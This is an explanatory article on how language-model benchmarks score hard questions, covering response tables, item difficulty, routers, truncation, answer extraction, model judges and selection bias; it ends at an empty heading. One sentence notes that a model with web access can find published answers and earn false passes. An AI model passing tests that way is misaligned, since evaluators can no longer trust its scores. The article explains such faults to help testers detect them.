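# Hard-question results and the limits of right-or-wrong scoring in comparing language models

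## What a question that few models answer correctly can show

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to prompts. Developers, buyers and researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks use binary correctness, which marks each answer right or wrong and scores a model by the share it gets right. As models improve, nearly all of them answer the easier questions correctly, and the remaining differences are in a smaller number of hard ones. Some of these are solved by only one or two models in the model pool, the set of models being compared. Sometimes a model solves such a question because it can do something the others cannot, but a lucky guess, a mistake in the answer key or a fault in the test run can produce the same pattern of scores.

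### The response table

Any such comparison starts with a response table that has one row per model and one column per question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Here is an invented example.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
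| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Models B and C both score 4, so they tie in a ranking by totals. But of the two, only B solves Q3 and Q4, and only C solves Q5 and Q6. If Q5 and Q6 are about contract law, someone choosing a model for legal work would lean towards C, though two questions are weak evidence. The totals don't show this difference, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes benchmark scores should also publish the results for each question.

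Each cell in the table comes from one attempt. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. The result depends on the model's success probability, which is its chance of answering that question correctly on a fresh attempt under fixed conditions. Two models with the same success probability of 0.3 on Q7 will still get different results 42% of the time if each answers once.

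Analysts who want to say something more general than "seven out of eight" estimate a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that they infer from many answers and use to explain them. They place questions on the same scale. A question's difficulty is the ability level at which a model has an even chance of answering it correctly, ignoring guessing. Its discrimination is how sharply success on it separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains both with a curve of the chance of success against ability, where difficulty is how far along the ability scale the curve sits and discrimination is how steeply it climbs. Difficulty in this sense differs from the share of models that fail, which depends on the models in the pool. For example, Q7 would look easy in a pool of A and its close relatives.

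A difficult question need not discriminate. Q7 and Q8 each have one solver out of five, so by a simple count they are equally hard. But the solver of Q7 is A, the best model on everything else, and the solver of Q8 is E, the worst. A common rough measure of discrimination, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also uses, is the correlation between success on a question and the score on all the others. For Q7 it is +0.83 and for Q8 it is −0.72. Five models are far too few to take such numbers seriously, but the pattern turns up in real data. Among 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the same paper found some with near-zero or negative discrimination across 66 models. Whole subjects can behave this way. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the MMLU subjects that separated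 models least were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, all of them relatively difficult. (When discrimination is close to zero the difficulty estimate itself becomes unstable, so "relatively difficult" deserves some caution here.)

Q8 also shows a limit of the single ability scale. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the standard statistical models that use such a scale give a more able language model a higher predicted chance of success on every question. E's success where A failed then has to be put down to chance, though E could also be good at what Q8 tests.

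### Six explanations for a lone success

Suppose exactly one model solves a question. At least six explanations fit, and they part ways when somebody collects more data.

| Explanation | Same question, fresh attempts | Reworded question | New questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher general ability | Solver mostly passes again | Solver still passes | Solver leads, and leads on other subjects too |
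| A particular strength | Solver mostly passes again | Solver still passes | Solver leads here but not elsewhere |
| Memorised material | Solver passes again | Solver often fails once details change | No lead |
| Luck | Solver usually fails, unless it runs without randomness | Solver falls back to its usual rate | No lead |
| Wrong answer key | Same pattern returns | Same pattern, until somebody corrects the key | No lead where the keys are right |
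| Fault in the run | Same pattern returns, until somebody repairs the fault | Same pattern wherever the fault recurs | Other models fail wherever the fault recurs |

A plain rerun is the easiest of these checks and mostly tests for luck. Luck is a plausible explanation on multiple-choice questions. If five models guess blindly among four options, exactly one of them will be right about 40% of the time. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), a comparison of quick decision models for AI agents, acknowledges that whether a small model "solves" a four-option question is partly a matter of chance. But a rerun can mislead, because many testers switch off the randomness in a model's output. A model that picked the correct option for no good reason will then pick it every time, so its success probability on that question will be close to 1 even though its answer doesn't reflect any knowledge of the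 subject. In that case, rewording the question or shuffling the options is a better test.

A model that has memorised an answer will also repeat it on a rerun, and may repeat it after a light paraphrase if the problem is still recognisable. It is harder to answer correctly from memory when the numbers are changed so that the correct answer changes.

When the answer key is wrong, the only model marked correct may be the only one that made the same mistake as the key. This is to be expected mainly on hard questions. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* had a separate language model relabel 360 cases without seeing the key or the other models' answers. It agreed with the key on 90.0% of the questions that both of two compared models had got right, 75.7% of those where they disagreed, and only 12.7% of those that both had got wrong. Doubtful labels are therefore concentrated among the questions that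 models fail, though the 12.7% figure can't be used to calculate the key's error rate, because switching from strict to lenient instructions flipped 28.1% of the labels re-judged in that group.

Faults in the run can make capable models fail. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), for instance, a limit on answer length cut off 65% of the answers to MMLU questions. Rerunning the test with the same limit would reproduce those failures.

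General ability and a particular strength predict the same results in the first two columns of the table. Only new questions, including some on other subjects, can distinguish them. More than one explanation can also apply to the same question. For example, one model may answer correctly from memory when two others would have solved the question with more room to write.

### The case of LLMRouterBench

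Research on routers offers a real example. A router is a program that reads each question and sends it to one model from a pool, ideally one that will answer correctly. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets to test routers. They split the models into a pool of 13 large flagship models and a pool of 20 small models with around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each small model answered 11,480 questions once. They trained routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

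For 410 questions, or 11.9% of the test set, at most three models in the small-model pool answered correctly. Two of the leading routers did badly on these questions. Avengers, which groups similar questions and relies on each model's record within a group, picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. EmbedLLM, which learns compact numerical descriptions of models and questions, did so 23.2% of the time. Li and colleagues call this a model-recall failure, meaning that the right specialist is in the pool but the router doesn't select it. They suggest that future routers should get better at recalling "rare-but-critical experts".

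"At most three" has to mean one, two or three, because the scores for each dataset imply that no model solved roughly 340 further test questions. If those had been among the 410, no router could have scored above about 17%. With one to three solvers out of twenty, picking a model at random would give a correct answer 5% to 15% of the time. So the routers beat chance, though perhaps only by favouring models that are strong overall.

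The specialist reading treats the other three-quarters of these questions as recoverable, which assumes, among other things, that the recorded successes would happen again. If each of the twenty models has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one succeeds in 88% of runs. An "oracle", an imaginary perfect router that gets credit whenever any model succeeds, would therefore pass in 88% of runs. No actual router could expect better than 10%, because none of the models is a specialist on that question. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) analyses this problem, and its companion paper, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), describes the oracle as a union over separate samples that can score higher than any router limited to one model per question.

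The best available evidence on how much of the gap comes from this kind of luck favours Li and colleagues. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that questions few models answered correctly made up 53% to 81% of the gap between routers and the oracle. On their own benchmark, with nine models, they also drew ten answers from each model to each question and took the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained, so sampling luck explains little of the gap there. This result may not fully carry over to the 410 questions, because a pool of twenty models offers more chances for a stray success than a pool of nine, and a majority vote doesn't correct for a model that consistently prefers option C for no good reason.

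The specialist reading also assumes that the specialist can be identified from the question. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) explain that a large gap to the oracle shows that some model in the pool had the right answer, but a router must predict which one from the prompt alone. In their test of eight models on four benchmarks, the oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, and the best router working from the prompt recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. As Shihab and colleagues also note, a router's failure does not prove that the prompt lacks the information, because a better router might extract it.

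The LLMRouterBench run also has a visible problem. It gives the small model MiMo-7B-RL-0530 a score of 0 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 4.0% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would earn about 25%. The model's developer, Xiaomi, reports in *MiMo* (2025) that the same version scored 80.1 and 70.2 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and 60.6 on the 198-question GPQA Diamond set. Different settings can change a score, but a score far below guessing suggests that answers were cut short or that the scoring program could not read them. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B may be another case. It gets 64.7% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, but only 25.0% on HumanEval, whose short exercises are much easier. Each such fault lowers the number of solvers recorded for questions that the model would have passed, which moves some of those questions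 into the group with three solvers or fewer.

Given the result from Lu and colleagues, many of the 410 questions probably have a model that would solve them again, but one answer per model and question isn't enough to tell how many.

### Three claims of rising strength

People make claims of very different strength about results like these. The weakest is that this model answered these questions correctly. That claim concerns a past event, and the response table supports it once someone has checked the answer key and the run.

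A stronger claim is that the model would pass similar questions. This claim concerns success probabilities over a whole class of questions, so anyone making it has to define the class. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test questions, and warns that a single failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a problem in reading the answer. A single pass calls for the same caution. Supporting the claim takes repeated attempts and, above all, new questions, since the original drew attention because this model had solved it.

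The strongest claim is that the model has an ability the others lack. New questions can test this claim only if they require the same ability and differ in everything else, which is hard to arrange. One task in bAbI, an older set of reading puzzles, is meant to test simple deduction with questions such as what a wolf is afraid of. When *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped 1,000 of these questions by which models solved them, the groups matched the answer words, with "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in a third. A model that tends to answer "wolf" would get hundreds of similar questions right and appear to be unusually good at deduction.

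A claim that other models lack a capability depends on why they failed. On a philosophical account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts from Harding and Sharadin, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so it can fail without lacking the capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who cheats and passes with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety, and observes that language model researchers worry almost exclusively about the cheat. For a claim about what other models lack, the anxious student matters just as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may still assign the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

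In the invented table, a single checked cell is enough to show that E solved Q8. To conclude that A, B, C and D lack whatever E used, a tester would have to see them fail on many questions like Q8, even with the prompt format, answer length and number of attempts that suit each model best.

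## Running and scoring the models so that a failure is a real failure

A 0 in the response table should mean that a model answered the question wrong, but it means only that a chain of programs gave no credit. A test program wraps the question in a prompt, the model writes until it stops or reaches its length limit, an extractor looks for the answer in the text, and a grader compares that answer with the key. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined this chain for eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. A single choice in setting up the chain could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. When they standardised these choices, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

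Hard questions suffer more from these faults, because they draw longer answers that run into limits more often.

Whether a failure is real also depends on the claim being tested. If a company's product stops every answer at 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), a model that needs 900 does fail in that product, even though it may well be able to solve the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and Japan, makes a similar distinction in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It says scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Testers should then tune those settings on questions that they keep out of the final results.

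### Prompt and answer format

Prompts usually tell the model how to format its answer, and some models give invalid output because of that instruction. The template for one of the cybersecurity benchmarks contained a placeholder where the answer letter belonged. Two of the ten models returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions. Three of these four were specialist cybersecurity models, so the fault could easily be mistaken for an effect of specialisation. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four. In the logs, this fault appears as many identical outputs that match the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes the same problem and reports the share of copied placeholders separately from accuracy.

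How much the wording matters otherwise is less clear. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five worked examples in five different orders, and the small model Qwen3-8B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. But when the research organisation Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with the reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged only from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that this spread was not statistically significant with 198 questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong when its phrasing changes. Prompts probably have little effect on current reasoning models' average scores on plain multiple-choice tests.

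A model's results on individual questions can change more than its total score does. When Berriche and colleagues changed only the sampling settings of one specialist model, its score moved by 40 points, a net change of 200 questions out of 500. But 274 questions switched between right and wrong, so roughly 37 of them must have switched in the opposite direction to the overall change.

A "hard" version of a benchmark can mislead if it also changes the prompt. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on programming tasks for quantum computers. One benchmark has a Standard and a Hard version with 151 tasks each. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial one, both scored about 65% on Standard, but 0.1% and 40.8% on Hard. The Hard prompts leave out two things that the Standard prompts supply, the line that imports the programming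 library Qiskit and the skeleton of the function to complete. The gap on Hard may therefore partly reflect the missing text rather than a difference in ability that Standard had hidden. In the matched pair of tasks that the paper prints, the job and the tests are the same in both versions. One failed Hard answer, from Claude Opus 4.6, was a valid program for a different quantum library, which the Qiskit test program could not evaluate.

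Seefried and colleagues therefore think the gap reflects the models' sensitivity to format and scaffolding as well as the difficulty of the questions. Since 96% of Gemma's Hard answers were valid Python, garbled output doesn't explain its collapse. The error messages would show whether missing imports explain it, and a tester could settle the matter by restoring the import line and the skeleton to the Hard prompts.

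On multiple-choice tests, a tester can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters instead of having it write an answer. This penalises models whose chat format puts something else where the program expects the letter. Verma got 75% to 77% from a larger Qwen model on MMLU with three compatible set-ups and 21.1% with an incompatible one. Neither method is reliable for every model. On a benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with written answers and 86.6% with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, so the method determines which model scores higher. A score near 25% on four-option questions, from a model that does well elsewhere, is a reason to check the set-up first.

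### Output limits and reasoning effort

The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one answer. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the model's score from 51.55% to 93.18% and reduced the share of answers that hit the limit from 59.2% to 0.2%. Raising it further to 4,096 changed seven final answers but corrected none.

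A tight token limit penalises models that write at length, regardless of what they know. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut one model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, but versions of the same model trained to be brief kept 61% to 62% at about that length. Reasoning models are affected most because they write out long working before they answer. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept the 256-token limit, the reasoning used all the tokens and accuracy fell to 8.4%.

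Even generous limits on answer length affect models unequally on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fewer than 1% of any model's answers hit that limit. On the harder AIME problems, the reasoning models hit it 6.8% to 11.4% of the time and the other models 0.3% to 6.8%.

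In the quantum audit, GPT-5 passed 46.5% of its attempts on the Standard tasks, well behind the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. But 316 of its 755 attempts contained no code, and 315 of those stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens. It passed about 80% of the attempts in which it wrote code. That figure overstates GPT-5's ability if the unfinished tasks were the harder ones, but the 46.5% score doesn't measure how well it programs.

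A stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the model's output when it appears, can cause the same problem. One cybersecurity benchmark used a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 writes a line break early in its reasoning, so it returned no answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

These faults are easy to see in a log that records why each answer stopped and how many tokens it used. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers. That overall threshold is too loose for work on rarely solved questions, because if 5% of answers are cut off and all of them fall on the hardest tenth of the questions, half of the answers there are unfinished. A more informative check, used in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), multiplies the share of truncated answers by the difference in pass rate between truncated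 and complete ones, and flags any result of 0.04 or more. The product is a cautious upper bound on the score lost to truncation, since truncated answers often belong to harder questions that the model might have failed anyway. For one reasoning model, raising the limit reduced truncation on a flagged task from 95.7% to 8.1%.

Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long they work before answering. Raising the effort without raising the limit can cut off answers that would otherwise have been finished. The setting may also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies, performance was the same at all three effort levels because the setting had not been passed on correctly. Token counts that don't rise with effort suggest this problem.

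When Epoch AI combines results across benchmarks, it takes each model's highest score over all effort settings and providers, which suits its aim of capturing the upper end of each model's capabilities. Taking the highest score would be risky for rarely solved questions, because a model with six recorded settings gets six times as many chances at a lucky success as a model with one.

### Tools and model providers

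Some tests let a model use tools such as a web browser or a code runner, through software that carries out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real programs, Epoch AI reports that changing this software alone changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. Failed tool calls in the log are a sign of this problem. Tools can also produce false passes, for example if a model with web access finds the published answers. Reviewers can detect these only by reading the logs of successful runs.

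Most testers reach models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. Provider problems affect newly released open models most, because providers are still fixing bugs in how they run them. In one experiment, Epoch AI found providers that returned errors when requests came too fast, sent empty or incomplete replies below the limit, or applied a lower limit than they advertised. It scored these errors as failures to show how much providers differ. On its public results page, it clears the errors before reporting a score, except in unusual cases.

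A provider's error message can be scored as an answer. One cybersecurity benchmark set a limit of five output tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, yet GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the extractor found letters in the error messages that matched the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### Getting the answer out of the text

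Verma ran three extractors on one saved set of GSM8K answers. The score was 90.37% when the extractor took the last number and 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker. It was only 54.59% when the extractor looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign, because that rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

Strict extraction penalises models that don't follow the requested format, and these are often small or specialised. In an audit of eight benchmarks, none of which was meant to test formatting, one cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when its answer had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right letter. The problem also gets worse on harder tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching extractor failed on 0.3% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the easy science questions of ARC Easy, 2.6% on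 MMLU and 25.2% on GPQA. It failed on only 7.4% of the 70-billion-parameter version's GPQA answers. In a table built from such results, the larger Llama would appear to be the only one of the two to solve some hard questions, whether or not the smaller one had also answered them correctly.

Leaving unreadable answers out of the score makes things worse. In one cybersecurity task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so the official method scored it at 100%, while counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. With a repaired set-up, the model scored 70.9%. Excluding unreadable answers does little harm when nearly all answers are readable, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which obtained a score for 99.9% of its answers. But that paper put refusals, empty replies and unreadable answers in one category, although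 a refusal needs a different remedy from a formatting problem.

The best check on an extractor is to read a sample of its results. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 responses and found that its extractor worked on 98.7% of them, with 0.9% false positives. It attributes the remaining failures to the models, which gave contradictory answers or repeated characters endlessly, but excludes these responses from the accuracy figures. If the models were at fault, counting the responses as failures would make more sense. Using a second language model as the extractor avoids many formatting problems, but that model can correct the answer while copying it out. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes extractors that did this, for example by removing stray hyphens that had made the answer wrong.

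### Exact matching or a model as judge

A grader can compare the extracted answer with the key, or a language model can read the whole response and judge it. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani used both methods. They ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 questions, for a total of 206,756 question-model pairs, and the judge was the same model as one of the four. They could use exact matching on MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The 256-token output limit on MMLU cut off the 65% of answers mentioned earlier, and 57% of MedQA answers reached the 512-token limit there.

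On MMLU the extractor found no letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest's. On MedQA the range was 5.2% to 0.6%. Most of the MMLU cases were truncated answers. The exact-match scores leave out every answer without an extracted letter, which favours the smallest model. Counting them as wrong would lower its MMLU score from 53.2% to about 46.6%.

The judge's scores were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On MMLU, they were lower than the exact-matching scores, by 10.9 points for the smallest model and 23.8 for the largest. On MedQA, they were too low for the two smaller models, by 4.8 and 8.2 points, and too high for the two larger ones, by 5.9 and 5.5. Garg and Sagtani suggest that the judge rewarded confident medical prose even when the chosen letter was wrong. On MMLU, it often marked down truncated answers that had already reached the right letter, so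 the output limit explains part of the gap there. These errors distort comparisons between models. On MMLU, the largest model led the smallest by 15.9 points according to the judge and by 28.9 according to exact matching.

Garg and Sagtani also estimate the share of questions that are "unsolvable" for the pool, meaning that no model solved them. By the judge's marks, this share is 20.5% for MMLU and 3.0% for MedQA. Their exact-match figures, about 17.9% and 16.7%, are the largest model's error rates, since it scored 82.1% and 83.3% by exact matching. A smaller model may have solved some of the questions it missed, so these figures may overstate the share that no model solved.

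A single model's error rate can be much higher than the share of questions that every model fails. By the judge's marks, the largest model failed 11.2% of the MedQA questions, but all four models failed on only 3.0%. Garg and Sagtani compare that 3.0% with 16.7% and take the gap as a sign that the judge hides unsolvable medical questions, but 3.0% is an all-fail rate and 16.7% is a single model's error rate. Since the judge was too generous to the larger models, the true all-fail rate is probably above 3.0%. Calculating it would require the exact-match result for every question and model, and the result would apply only to these four models. When Garg and Sagtani gave 1,155 of the "unsolvable" questions to DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer, it solved 46.7% of those from MMLU and 36.2% of those from MedQA.

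A judge can also be inconsistent. In the quantum audit, one judge passed a correct program and failed another that was identical character for character.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks avoid most of these problems by running the model's code against tests, but the tests can be faulty too. On the quantum benchmark QuanBench-117, all 15 models failed the same 17 of the 117 tasks in all five attempts. Three very different models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model trained for Qiskit) each solved all of the other 100, which suggests that the problem may lie in the tasks. Seefried and colleagues found that the main recorded error on all 17 tasks came from an import in the benchmark's own reference or test code. Some answers failed before reaching that import, so the fault does not prove that the models would otherwise have solved these tasks.

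The current version of the same scoring program can also pass wrong answers. It loads its tests without running them, and it leaves the reference solution in memory, so an empty answer can be scored using that solution. One circuit by Claude Opus 4.6 was recorded as a pass but was incorrect. Seefried and colleagues want all the old results re-run before anyone relies on them.

Their own new benchmark was also faulty. In two of its six topics, the tests required details that the prompts did not ask for. Removing those checks and rescoring the saved answers raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 0% to 94.1% on one topic and from 1.2% to 92.9% on the other.

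### Wrong, unfinished or unreadable

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) sorted answers by how they ended before checking whether they were right. They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and set a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Outcome | Qwen (450 answers) | DeepSeek (300 answers) |
|---|---|---|
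| Marked correct | 373 | 225 |
| Finished and readable, marked wrong | 24 | 68 |
| Finished but unreadable | 3 | 2 |
| Hit the limit after giving an answer | 1 | 0 |
| Hit the limit without an answer | 49 | 5 |

Qwen is ahead by 7.9 points, but most of its failures are unfinished answers, while most of DeepSeek's are answers that the rule-based grader rejected. When Yang and Hou ran the DeepSeek models again with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the models completed all five answers they had left unfinished, and three were correct. Yang and Hou did not repeat the Qwen mathematics run with the higher limit.

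They then had three language models regrade 164 rejected answers, some of them from DeepSeek's longer run. All three accepted 118, so the rule-based grader had evidently missed many equivalent forms of the right answer. With these corrections, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points at the 2,048-token limit. But the regrading covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures at that limit and only 24 of Qwen's 77. Also, 10.9% of Qwen's answers were still unfinished, which is more than DeepSeek's new lead. The data therefore don't show which group is better at these problems.

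### A logging checklist

The International Network advises testers to keep every input and output, including the judge's, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends doing a small trial run first and reading failed answers closely. A tester who has saved the raw text can fix an extractor or grader and rescore every model without rerunning them.

Each attempt then needs one of the following codes, or a code for a correct answer.

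| Code | When it applies | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The model finished, and its readable answer fails against a checked key or test | Extracted answer, key, grader version | Enter 0 |
| Cut off | The answer hit the output limit or a stop sequence too early | Reason for stopping, limit, tokens spent on reasoning and on the answer | Raise the limit or remove the stop sequence, then rerun |
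| Unreadable | The model finished, but the extractor found no valid answer | Full text, extractor version | Read it, repair the extractor, rescore all models |
| Refused | The model declined to answer | Full text, safeguard settings | Report separately from ability |
| Infrastructure failure | Provider error, timeout, unexplained empty reply, or a fault in the test code | Error message, provider, number of retries | Repair and rerun |

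The judge's output can fail in the same ways. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) could not read a score from up to 3% of each judge's replies, and logged those replies before excluding them.

If a rerun isn't possible, the cell should stay blank. The tester can then calculate the score twice, counting every blank first as a failure and then as a success. Seefried and colleagues did this for a model that had finished only 45 of 67 tasks, and its score could have been anywhere from 35.8% to 68.7%. The same method works for a single question. If one model passed, three failed and one hit its limit, the question has either one solver or two, so the tester can't be sure that only one model solved it.

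## Choosing the hard questions and checking their answer keys

Once the response table is clean, the tester has to decide which questions count as hard. Researchers use four main definitions, which pick out different questions.

### Four definitions of "hard"

| Definition | A question is hard if | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few solvers | At most a stated number of models in the pool answer it correctly | A response table | The count changes with the pool, and bad luck and wrong keys pass for difficulty |
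| Estimated difficulty | A statistical model places it high on the ability scale | Results from many models of varied ability | A wrong key can look like extreme difficulty |
| Human difficulty | People often get it wrong | Records of human results | People and models fail on different questions |
| Filtering | Chosen models failed it when the test was built | Access to those models | The test is biased against those models and dates quickly |

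The simplest way to find hard questions is to count how many models solve each one, but that count depends as much on the models tested as on the question. MMLU-Pro's designers meant it to be harder than MMLU, yet *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found that a substantial share of its questions were very easy for 72 models from after June 2024. The count also depends on how many models attempted each question. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a response table with 19 models and 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only 39% of its cells hold a result. That averages about seven models per question, so when the table shows only one model solving a question, as few as six others may have tried it.

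Estimated difficulty comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate abilities and question properties together. The common two-parameter model describes a question only by its difficulty and discrimination. Its estimates depend on which language models passed as well as how many, so a question passed by three strong models and one passed by three weak models can get different estimates. But it assumes that the answer key is right. If strong language models keep "failing" a question because its key is wrong, the error can only appear in the estimates as extreme difficulty or poor discrimination.

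How hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related prompts.

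In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared how hard the same questions were for students and for language models. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, with difficulty estimates based on the students' results. They trained probes, simple formulas that make predictions from the numbers inside a model after it has read a question but before it starts to answer. Some probes predicted how hard students found the question, and others predicted how often the model would succeed.

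Human difficulty was easier to predict than the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values (1 means the same order) was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's estimate of model difficulty and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Part of that fall may be noise, because the probe also got worse at predicting the model's actual success rate, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40.

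Better evidence comes from predicting which questions GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong when its final answer was the majority of five attempts. The probe predicted these failures better than the students' results did at every effort level. If the same questions were hard for models and students, the students' results should have been the better predictor, since they measure human difficulty directly and the probe only estimates it. Human difficulty is therefore useful for comparing models with people, but testers who want questions that separate models from each other should use model results.

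### Selection bias

Choosing questions by their results biases any score computed from the same results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. In one run, it misses about 700. If a test builder keeps only those questions, the model's score on them from that run is 0%. On a rerun, it would answer about 210 of them correctly, or 30%, although neither the model nor the questions have changed.

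The rebound is smaller when the model has no chance on some of the questions. Suppose it always fails half of the 1,000 and has a success probability of 0.6 on the other half, so it still averages 0.3. It then fails all 500 questions in the first half and about 200 in the second. On a rerun it passes about 120 of these 700, or 17%. In general, the expected rerun score on the failed questions is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the success probability on each question. A low rerun score means that most failures were repeatable.

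The same bias can make a model look like a specialist. If models A and B each have a 0.3 probability of answering each of the 1,000 questions correctly, luck alone will lead A to pass and B to fail about 210 of them. On those 210, A's recorded score is 100% and B's is 0%. On a rerun of those questions, both would score about 30%.

One remedy is to use one run to select the hard questions and another to measure performance on them. Like any rerun, the second run has to allow some randomness or change the wording.

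A fresh run removes the effect of luck, but the questions may still suit some models better than others. The model that always fails the first half of the questions has a 0.6 chance on each question in the second half. A rival with the reverse chances would be equally good overall. But on the 700 questions that the first model failed, the rival would score about 43% on a fresh run and the first model about 17%.

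To avoid this, the tester can choose the hard questions using one set of models and compare a different set on them. In a pool of 20, someone comparing A and B could call a question hard if at most three of the other 18 models solve it. The tester should also leave close relatives of A or B out of the selection, because related models tend to fail on the same questions. To check whether one family of models strongly affects the selection, the tester can repeat it, leaving out a different developer's models each time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* ran this check with 122 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and its measures of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable.

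### Humanity's Last Exam

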